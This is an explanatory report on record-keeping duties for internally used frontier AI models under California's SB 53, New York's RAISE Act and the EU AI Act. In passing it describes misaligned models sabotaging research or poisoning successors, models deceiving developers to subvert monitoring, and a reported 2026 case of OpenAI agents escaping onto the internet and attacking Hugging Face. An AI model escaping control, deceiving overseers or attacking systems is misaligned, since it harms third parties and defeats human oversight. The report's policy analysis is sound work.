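# Record-keeping duties for internally used frontier AI models in California, New York and the European Union

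## What is being recorded, and which laws apply

A frontier AI model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and training one takes an enormous amount of computing. The companies that develop these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sell access to some of them. They also use their models internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and may do so for months before a release or without any release at all. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules that require these companies to record certain information about their models. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU's duties come from the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them.

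The rules differ in what a company must write, how long it must keep it and who can see it. None of them begins with a list of the company's models, which an outsider might ask for first. Such a list would be longer than the product names suggest because of how developers make models.

### From one training run to many models

A model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Training changes the weights in many small steps. Along the way, engineers save copies, called checkpoints, so that they can recover from a hardware failure without losing the whole run, test the model's progress, or go back to an earlier state. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware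 can run a checkpoint, even one from halfway through training.

Developers then train the finished model further. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs and adjust the weights towards higher scores. Both kinds of training produce more checkpoints. In distillation, the developer uses a large model's outputs to train another model, usually a smaller and cheaper one. The new model has its own weights, but much of its behaviour comes from the large one.

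A model version is one form of a model as somebody uses it. A developer can create a new version without changing the weights, by connecting the model to tools, removing a filter, or changing the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. So two versions may share a checkpoint, and what staff consider one version may run on a new checkpoint every week.

Suppose a developer finishes training a large base model. It fine-tunes the last checkpoint into an assistant that refuses dangerous requests and, separately, into a copy for its safety testers that refuses nothing. It fine-tunes another copy on the company's source code, and a month later gives that copy permission to start training runs on the company's machines. It also distils the assistant into a smaller, cheaper model. Customers get the assistant, which is the only version the public knows about. Leaving the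 base model aside, the company now has five model versions built on four sets of weights, plus any intermediate checkpoints it has not deleted.

The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, in research. It also lists permissions that a company might grant internally but would never grant a customer, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. A single model that the company has assessed can become several variants, each of which then changes separately. Customers want a stable version of a product, and each release gives the developer a reason to number and document what it ships. Neither pressure exists inside the company, so a team can keep fine-tuning a model without ever reaching a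 point at which it is obviously a new one.

### Internal use, and why outsiders want records of it

Internal use means use of a model by the company that developed it, whether or not the company also releases it. Some researchers define it more narrowly. Kwon and Casper count only systems that are available exclusively within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately drops that condition and counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. Under the exclusive definition, a model would drop out of the records on the day of its release, even if staff went on using it to write training code. The privileged-task definition would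 leave out an employee's use of an unreleased model to draft emails, which is also internal use. The California and New York statutes refer to a developer's "internal use" of its frontier models, with no exception for models that are also on sale.

AI developers' internal use of their own models is well documented. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They also cite OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a report by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

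Outsiders care about records of internally used models mainly because they have few other sources of information about them. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors analyze it, whatever the developer chooses to disclose. None of this happens with a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

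Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned or compromised model used for AI research could distort safety findings, slip exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. If this were discovered, investigators would need a record of descent to find out which later models the suspect one had helped to make. Outsiders could also use the record to check a company's later claims. Theft is a further concern, even when nobody is using the model. Both state statutes define catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "storage", so the law does not treat a checkpoint as harmless just because it sits unused on a disk.

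Charnock and colleagues concede that details of a model's family or computing budget could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, and that a description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Frequent testing is also expensive. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. That seems right, though a regulator's files can leak and somebody still has to write the records. Most of these concerns are about publication, and they apply much less to a record that a company writes and keeps to itself.

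### Writing, keeping, handing over and publishing

For that reason it is worth separating four duties that discussions of "transparency" tend to run together. A law can require a company to create a record, to keep it for some period, to hand it to an authority, or to publish it. SB 53 has an example of each:

- A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. (The same provision also makes the company publish it.)
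- When a developer blacks out part of a document that it publishes under the law, it must retain the unredacted information for five years.
- A large developer must transmit summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a state office.
- A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means, roughly, when it makes the model available to a third party.

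None of the four implies the others. Sending the state a summary does not oblige a company to keep the full assessment behind it, which would require a separate rule. Giving a document to the government also does not make it public. CalMatters (2025) reported that members of the public cannot use records requests to obtain the incident reports that developers send to California's emergency office. The office may share those reports with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. SB 53 also exempts the summaries about internal use from the state's public records law.

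Some duties to hand over information also apply only when the authority asks. On paper, these duties can extend even to a model's code and weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that an authority has to know that a model exists before it can ask for documents about it.

### A yardstick: the checkpoint registry

What would a full record look like? One answer is a checkpoint registry, a maintained list of a developer's checkpoints and model versions. Each entry would have eight fields:

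1. Identity: a name or number that picks out this checkpoint or version and no other, with its date of creation.
2. Lineage: the checkpoint it came from, and what the developer did to get from that one to this one.
3. Training compute: the number of computing operations that went into it, including those spent on the models it descends from.
4. Location of the weights: every storage system, data centre or outside company that holds a copy.
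5. Access: the people, teams, outside parties and other AI systems that can run the model, change it or copy it.
6. Test results: the evaluations that somebody ran on this particular version, with dates and outcomes.
7. Uses: the tasks the model performs, and the tools and permissions it has while performing them.
8. Deletion: whether and when the developer destroyed the weights, backups included.

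No law defines such a registry. It is a reference point for comparing the regimes, and an empty field does not indicate that a company has broken a rule.

Several of the fields are harder to fill in than they look. The identity field needs a convention for how much fine-tuning makes a new entry, and any convention will be somewhat arbitrary for a model that changes daily. Test results have to be recorded against the right version. In the invented example above, a reader would learn very little about the copy that refuses nothing from a reassuring test of the assistant. Deletions need to be recorded so that later readers can tell whether the company destroyed a model or just stopped mentioning it. A complete entry for every intermediate save would be wasteful, since many of them will never run again. A sensible registry would give those one line each, showing where they came from, where they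 are stored and when they were deleted.

The closest published proposal is probably Charnock and colleagues' table of example disclosures. Under it, developers would explain how internal models relate to public ones, how the models score on selected benchmarks, what kinds of task they perform and roughly how many employees have access. These disclosures cover much of lineage, test results, uses and access. The table omits training compute, deletion and the location of weights, and because its questions concern a company's internally deployed models in general, a company could answer them all without listing any checkpoints.

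New York's registration scheme covers companies, though it could be mistaken for a registry of models. Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, requires large developers to file a statement with the state. The details it lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, not models. Kwon and Casper describe the result as a baseline registry.

### The three regimes

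| Regime | Legal status | Date of effect | Who is covered | Authority that receives documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding state law, signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding state law, signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, named DIGIT |
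| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; Code published 10 July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for those posing "systemic risk"; the Code applies to companies that sign it | The European Commission's AI Office |

In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the EU AI Act's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and that the AI Office can designate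 smaller models as well. CSIS also reports that in May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI put three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. These are outsiders' estimates and cover only notable models on the market, so they don't show how many unreleased models would qualify.

SB 53's starting date is 1 January 2026, as given in DLA Piper's law firm alert *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). CSIS incorrectly gives January 2027, which is the starting date of New York's law. SB 53 also places some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large ones, so CSIS is wrong to describe it as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

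California's system is already running. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can confidentially submit incident reports and the summaries about internal use. New York's system will start soon. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of the act in March 2026. The receiving office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, opened its registration portal on 10 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives large developers' registration deadline as 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

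Most of the EU's duties for AI models start when a company places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. Extending those duties to a model that only the company's own staff use takes some legal argument.

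## California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly mentions internal use, so it clearly applies to models the public never sees. It is less clear what a company must write about those models, which depends on a few definitions and verbs. The enacted text puts the developers' duties in a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code (sections 22757.10 to 22757.16) and adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code.

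### Which risks and which models

Most of the Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore requires a company to write almost nothing about an internal model that is merely unreliable or biased.

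A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Section 22757.11 counts the original training run and adds any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards, so the total grows down a line of descent. Take the invented company from earlier and suppose that its base model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations:

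| Saved model | Operations that count | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, halfway through training | 0.6 × 10^26 | No |
| Base model, finished | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Copy that refuses nothing, after brief fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^26 + 0.001 × 10^26 = 1.201 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Smaller distilled model | 0.2 × 10^26 of its own | Probably not |

The halfway checkpoint falls outside the definition even though the company is already a frontier developer, since a developer qualifies when it starts training a model on which it intends to use the threshold amount of computation. The distilled model is harder to classify because the definition counts later work on "a preceding foundation model", and a distilled model that starts from fresh weights is arguably not a modification of an earlier model. On that reading, a company could use one throughout its research without having to tell the state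 anything about it.

SB 53 defines "deploy" but not "internal use", and its definitions contain no rule for distinguishing one model from the next. To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". One outside customer is enough, so an unannounced release to a few partners counts. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. The Act defines "affiliate", roughly a company under common control, but uses the term only for adding up revenue. The text therefore leaves unclear whether a company that shares a model with a sister company has deployed it or is still using it internally.

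### The published framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. Three of them reach models that the company has not released:

- Item (4) is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Item (7) is how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders.
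- Item (10) is how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The Act does not define "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff with access to the model, the computing power used to run it, how long it is used, or the sensitivity of the work. These measures can conflict. If twelve engineers let one checkpoint launch training runs while five thousand employees use another to draft emails, only the second is in extensive use by headcount, but the first could do far more damage. A developer can choose a meaning and publish it, or repeat the word "extensively" in its framework and decide case by case.

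The word "extensively" limits only the review step in item (4). Item (10) has no such qualifier, so the framework has to describe an approach to internal use on any scale. Item (4) also ties the review to a decision to start using a model extensively. A model may spread from team to team without such a decision, leaving no obvious point at which the review is due.

Item (7) comes closest to covering the location and access fields of a checkpoint registry. A security team can hardly protect copies of weights it has lost track of, so a serious programme needs some kind of inventory. But the Act requires only a description of the security practices, and that description is public, so the company has good reason to keep it general.

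*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The framework is therefore a statement of method, and two companies can comply with very different frameworks. Each company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act does not require a company to keep the superseded version, online or otherwise.

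### A report for released models only

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. Every frontier developer's report must include seven basic items, among them the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a model, can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

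If a company's staff use a model for six months before its release, the company must summarize on release day the risk assessments it made under its framework, which may include some from the internal period. It need not disclose when internal use began, what the model did in those months, or which earlier checkpoints staff ran. If the company never releases the model, it never has to produce a report. The committee's staff cited this limit as a reason for the separate summary on internal use, since "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

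### The internal-use summary

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large developer to send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies "another reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing. The Act sets no maximum interval and gives the office no explicit authority over the schedule.

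SB 53 also does not specify what a summary must contain. A summary could cover each model separately, with the date and result of every test, or discuss all of the company's internal models together in a page. Cal OES's public reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, reproduces subdivision (d) beside the link to the portal but offers no template and does not explain what an assessment is.

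According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. Late amendments replaced that disclosure with confidential summaries.

A large developer that makes no assessment of internal use between January and March probably does not break the law by sending nothing in April. The verb in subdivision (d) is "transmit", and "any assessment" in ordinary English means whatever assessments there are. The legislature used direct verbs when it wanted developers to do more. A large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" its framework and "shall review" it every year, but the section has no matching "shall assess". An earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to assess before deployment whether a model could cause critical harm.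 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

There is a case for the stricter reading. A three-month cycle would be an odd thing to write into law if a company could comply by reporting nothing, and the Act says its provisions "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists assessing catastrophic risks among the Act's requirements for large developers. But AGORA's editors had not validated that summary, and it would be accurate on either reading because the framework can also create a duty to assess.

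The duty that arises through the framework does not depend on which reading is right, but it does depend on the company's own wording. Item (10) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "assessing and managing" risk from internal use, and the company must then comply with what it wrote. If it promised an assessment before any new model gains access to training code, skipping one is a breach, and once it has made the assessment it owes the state a summary. If it promised only one assessment a year, it could have nothing to send in three of the four quarters. If it ruled out assessing internal use altogether, the Attorney General could argue that the framework does not comply, since that would be a strange approach to "assessing" risk. However, the committee's staff described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, and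 "whether" leaves some room for a company to say that it does not.

The Act does not require a developer with nothing to report to say so. If officials receive nothing in April, they cannot tell whether a company made no assessment or made an alarming one and did not report it. They have somewhat more protection against a false summary, because subdivision (e) prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether public or confidential, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

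### Five years, for redacted information

The Act's only retention period for developers is in section 22757.12(f)(2). When a developer publishes a document to comply with that section, it may redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The Act gives no starting date for the five years, though the date of publication is the natural one.

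SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only information that a company writes in a document and then redacts, so a company can avoid the rule by writing less. For example, if a draft system card says "The model completed 14 of the 20 stages of the simulated attack" and the company redacts the 14, it must keep that number for five years. It does not have to keep the logs of the simulated attack, because they were never part of the document. If the company had written only that the model "made substantial progress", it would have redacted nothing and would not have to keep the number.

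The internal-use summaries fall outside the rule because developers send them to the state rather than publishing them. Leaving a worrying result out of a summary is not a redaction under subdivision (f), and no other provision requires the developer to keep the underlying assessment. Incident reports are also outside the rule because they are confidential and fall under a different section. SB 1047 would have gone further here too, by requiring developers to retain the results of their assessments.

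### What the penalties cover

Under section 22757.15, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that subdivision (e) prohibits;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The list does not include failure to retain a record. Destroying the unredacted material behind a published report probably doesn't make the report noncompliant, because the penalty is for failing to publish or transmit a proper document, and the report was proper when it was published. A penalty would be easier to justify if the company had promised in its framework to keep records. For example, a company that says there that it keeps evaluation records for three years but deletes them after one has failed to comply with its framework. A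 company that makes no such promise avoids this liability, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The list also applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must still keep redacted information and report incidents, but section 22757.15 sets no penalty if it fails to do so. The Attorney General might instead sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices generally, and SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept a missing file as the basis for such a claim.

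The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower figure is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a developer becomes "large". Penalties for repeated violations could total more than $1 million.

### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

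- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

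The reporting form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model". The last item is the only place in the Act where a developer must link a specific event to internal use. The form doesn't have to identify the checkpoint or version involved. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

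Under these thresholds, if somebody copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not by itself be reportable. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's view that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion fits none of the first three categories. The deception category might cover agents that trick their developer in order to leave a test environment, but only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

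The 15-day period also starts at discovery, so it will start late or never if a company monitors its internal models badly. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the company says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it days later.

Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting standards. A developer can then choose to follow it instead of SB 53's reporting rules, even if it does not require a report to California.

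### Who can see the records, or demand more

The exemption from California's public records law also covers employees' reports. The Act allows incident reports and employees' reports to be shared with the legislature, the governor, and federal and state agencies, but its provision on sharing does not mention internal-use summaries. For those summaries, Cal OES must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". It is unclear whether those personnel include the Attorney General's staff, who would have to bring any case over a deficient summary.

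Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the Act does not require it to review their internal-use summaries. The Act also gives the office no power to inspect a developer's premises, question its staff or demand the assessment behind a summary. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's records.

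The Attorney General has investigative powers from outside SB 53 and used them in 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The caption of the complaint cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

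Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He also states in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the figure is right, an investigation under general law revealed episodes that SB 53's reporting would not have, unless each had met the Act's thresholds.

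A subpoena cannot fully replace a record-keeping rule, because it can produce only records that still exist. Companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect litigation, but that does not help if an engineer deleted the test logs the year before. Investigators also need to know what to request, a difficulty that Kwon and Casper raised about regulators.

### Employees as a check

Employees may know which assessments exist and what a summary left out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting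 from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. Anyone who makes a disclosure receives monthly updates, and officers and directors see the disclosures and responses at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a disclosure is excluded from seeing that disclosure and the response to it. The Act sets no retention period for the additional internal documents this process creates.

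SB 53's whistleblower protections are a narrow check on record-keeping. A risk analyst who sees the company send Cal OES a misleading summary can report a violation. But deleting raw test results usually does not violate the Act, so an analyst who reports it would have to argue that the deletion created a specific and substantial danger. An infrastructure engineer who manages stored checkpoints may not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill.

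### Pressure to amend the Act

The Hugging Face attack brought calls for a stronger law, including from OpenAI, the company responsible. In August 2026 it urged that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Wiener, who wrote the Act, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047.

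Much also depends on how officials apply the existing text. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treated the level of detail in frameworks and the handling of incident information as design choices California still has to make. They also wrote that the state will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

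By 1 January 2027, in the first scheduled review of the Act's definitions, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "deploy", and the Act does not define "internal use" or "extensively". Starting in 2027, Cal OES must also produce annual reports with anonymized information about incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Neither office has to cover the internal-use summaries in its report.

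## New York's RAISE Act before and after its 2026 amendment

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have required companies to keep the test results behind their safety claims. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the amended law does not require companies to keep these test results. It applies from 1 January 2027, but many online summaries still describe the earlier version.

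### The duty to keep test results

In December, Hochul signed S6953-B, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It covered "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and adopt safeguards against "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

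Under section 1421(1)(d), the company also had to record, "as and when reasonably possible", the specific tests and results used in any assessment that the section or the company's own protocol required. The record had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The company had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

In the earlier example, a model completed 14 of the 20 stages of a simulated attack. SB 53 lets the company delete that score if it publishes only the words "made substantial progress". S6953-B would have required the company to keep the score whatever it published, provided its protocol called for the test. The company would presumably also have had to keep a record of the 20 stages, the instructions and tools the model received, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, because an outsider could not repeat the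 test without them. A company could not easily have avoided these duties by leaving tests out of its protocol, because the protocol had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, including the risk that somebody could use it to create another frontier model.

The duty still had gaps. It covered the testing procedure, so a company could have complied without keeping the weights of the model it tested or noting which checkpoint it used. Someone who later followed the recorded procedure exactly on a different checkpoint might have got a different score without knowing why. The duty also didn't cover informal experiments that neither the law nor the protocol required. Although the Attorney General could demand a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol, S6953-B gave officials no matching right to see the test records. The records would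 have existed, but officials would have had to seek them through general investigative powers, like those California's Attorney General used with OpenAI.

Under S6953-B, a company that violated any part of section 1421, including its retention rules, faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

### Which internal uses it would have reached

These duties applied "before deploying" a model, and S6953-B defined "deploy" far more broadly than SB 53 does. A company deployed a frontier model if it made the model available to third parties or simply used it. There were exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", for evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models", and for complying with federal or state law. For a model that never leaves the company, the definition works out roughly as follows:

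| What the company does with its unreleased model | Deployment under S6953-B? |
|---|---|
| Staff draft emails or analyse sales figures with it | Yes |
| Engineers write code for the company's products with it | Yes |
| It writes training code or generates training data for a different frontier model | Probably |
| It generates data for its own further training | No, this is developing the model |
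| Safety testers try to make it misbehave | No, this is evaluating the model |
| It grades the answers of another frontier model | No, this is evaluating another frontier model |
| It sits in storage and nobody runs it | No |

Using a model to build its successor is the hardest case to classify and the one that worries safety researchers most. The exception for evaluation mentions "other frontier models" but the exception for training does not, which suggests that lawmakers meant the training exception to cover only work on the model itself. On that reading, a company that let an internal model launch training runs for the next generation would have needed test records for the internal model. A developer could reply that the successor is a later version of the same model, and S6953-B had no rule for deciding when a modified model becomes a new one. It is therefore unclear whether the exception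 would have covered OpenAI's use of Codex to debug the training run for Codex releases.

In practice the exceptions might not have mattered much, because the duty applied to the model, not to each use of it. A company that only evaluated a model did not have to keep test records under this provision, but once an engineer used the same model to write code for a product, the company had deployed it. S6953-B had no equivalent of the word "extensively", so on its face even light use counted.

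The retention period would also have pushed companies to keep better records of use. If staff stopped using a model in September 2027, the company would have had to keep its test records until September 2032. If one team went on using the model until 2030, the company would have had to keep them until 2035. To delete the records safely, a company would have needed to know when the last team stopped using the model, which a checkpoint registry would show under uses and deletion.

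S6953-B also covered some distilled models, which probably fall outside SB 53. The parent had to be a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and the distilled model had to cost more than $5 million. Suppose the invented company's base model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, cost $150 million at market prices for cloud computing. Its distilled model used a sixth as many operations (0.2 × 10^26), so it cost about $25 million at the same prices, well over the $5 million threshold. If computing prices had fallen and the base model had cost only $90 million to train, neither it nor any model distilled from it would have been a frontier model.

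### How the amendment replaced the text

Governor Hochul had unusual influence over the final wording. New York's legislature traditionally does not send a bill to the governor until the governor requests it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that lawmakers agree to make after the signature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that Hochul reportedly threatened either to replace the entire text with California's law or to veto the bill. She and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, then settled on a compromise that used much of California's text and preserved several of New York's provisions, but not the test-record duty.

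Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, S6953-B, on 19 December 2025. The amendment, S8828, is the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). It passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, according to PolicyRisk's *S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

S6953-B was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and the amendment, S8828, followed eight days later. On a literal reading, the old duties were in force for about a week, although the amendment is commonly said to have repealed the old text before it took effect. Section 3 of S8828 immediately moved the old act's starting date to 1 January 2027, and section 5 makes the repeal and the new text take effect on that same day. The test-record duty will therefore be repealed on the day it would have resumed. The state's online code, the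 New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), already shows only the new article.

Law firms' client alerts from before the amendment are out of date. Alston & Bird describe a duty to keep safety protocols while a model is deployed and for five years afterwards. An alert on JD Supra says that its summary is based on the bill as signed. Other alerts describe duties that were not in S6953-B. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit, with a report that the company would keep for the life of the model plus five years. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* cites an earlier print of the bill, A6453-A, when it describes audit duties, so the mistake may have come from an outdated print. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, though written after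 the amendment, also attributes to the original act an audit requirement and a whistleblower section that S6953-B lacks.

Readers can quickly tell which version of the Act a summary describes by its terms. The original text required a "safety and security protocol" from "large developers", while the amended text requires a "frontier AI framework" from "large frontier developers".

### Reasons for the change

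Hochul's reason, given in a memorandum accompanying her signature, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She wrote that the agreed changes would add published frameworks "with standardized criteria". The findings at the start of S8828 similarly call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

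S6953-B prohibited a company from deploying a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, without explaining how much risk was unreasonable. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* objected that this gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion. The objection is reasonable for parts of the bill, such as this prohibition, but it applies poorly to the test-record duty, which specified what companies had to record, in how much detail and for how long. The amendment did not replace that duty with anything more specific.

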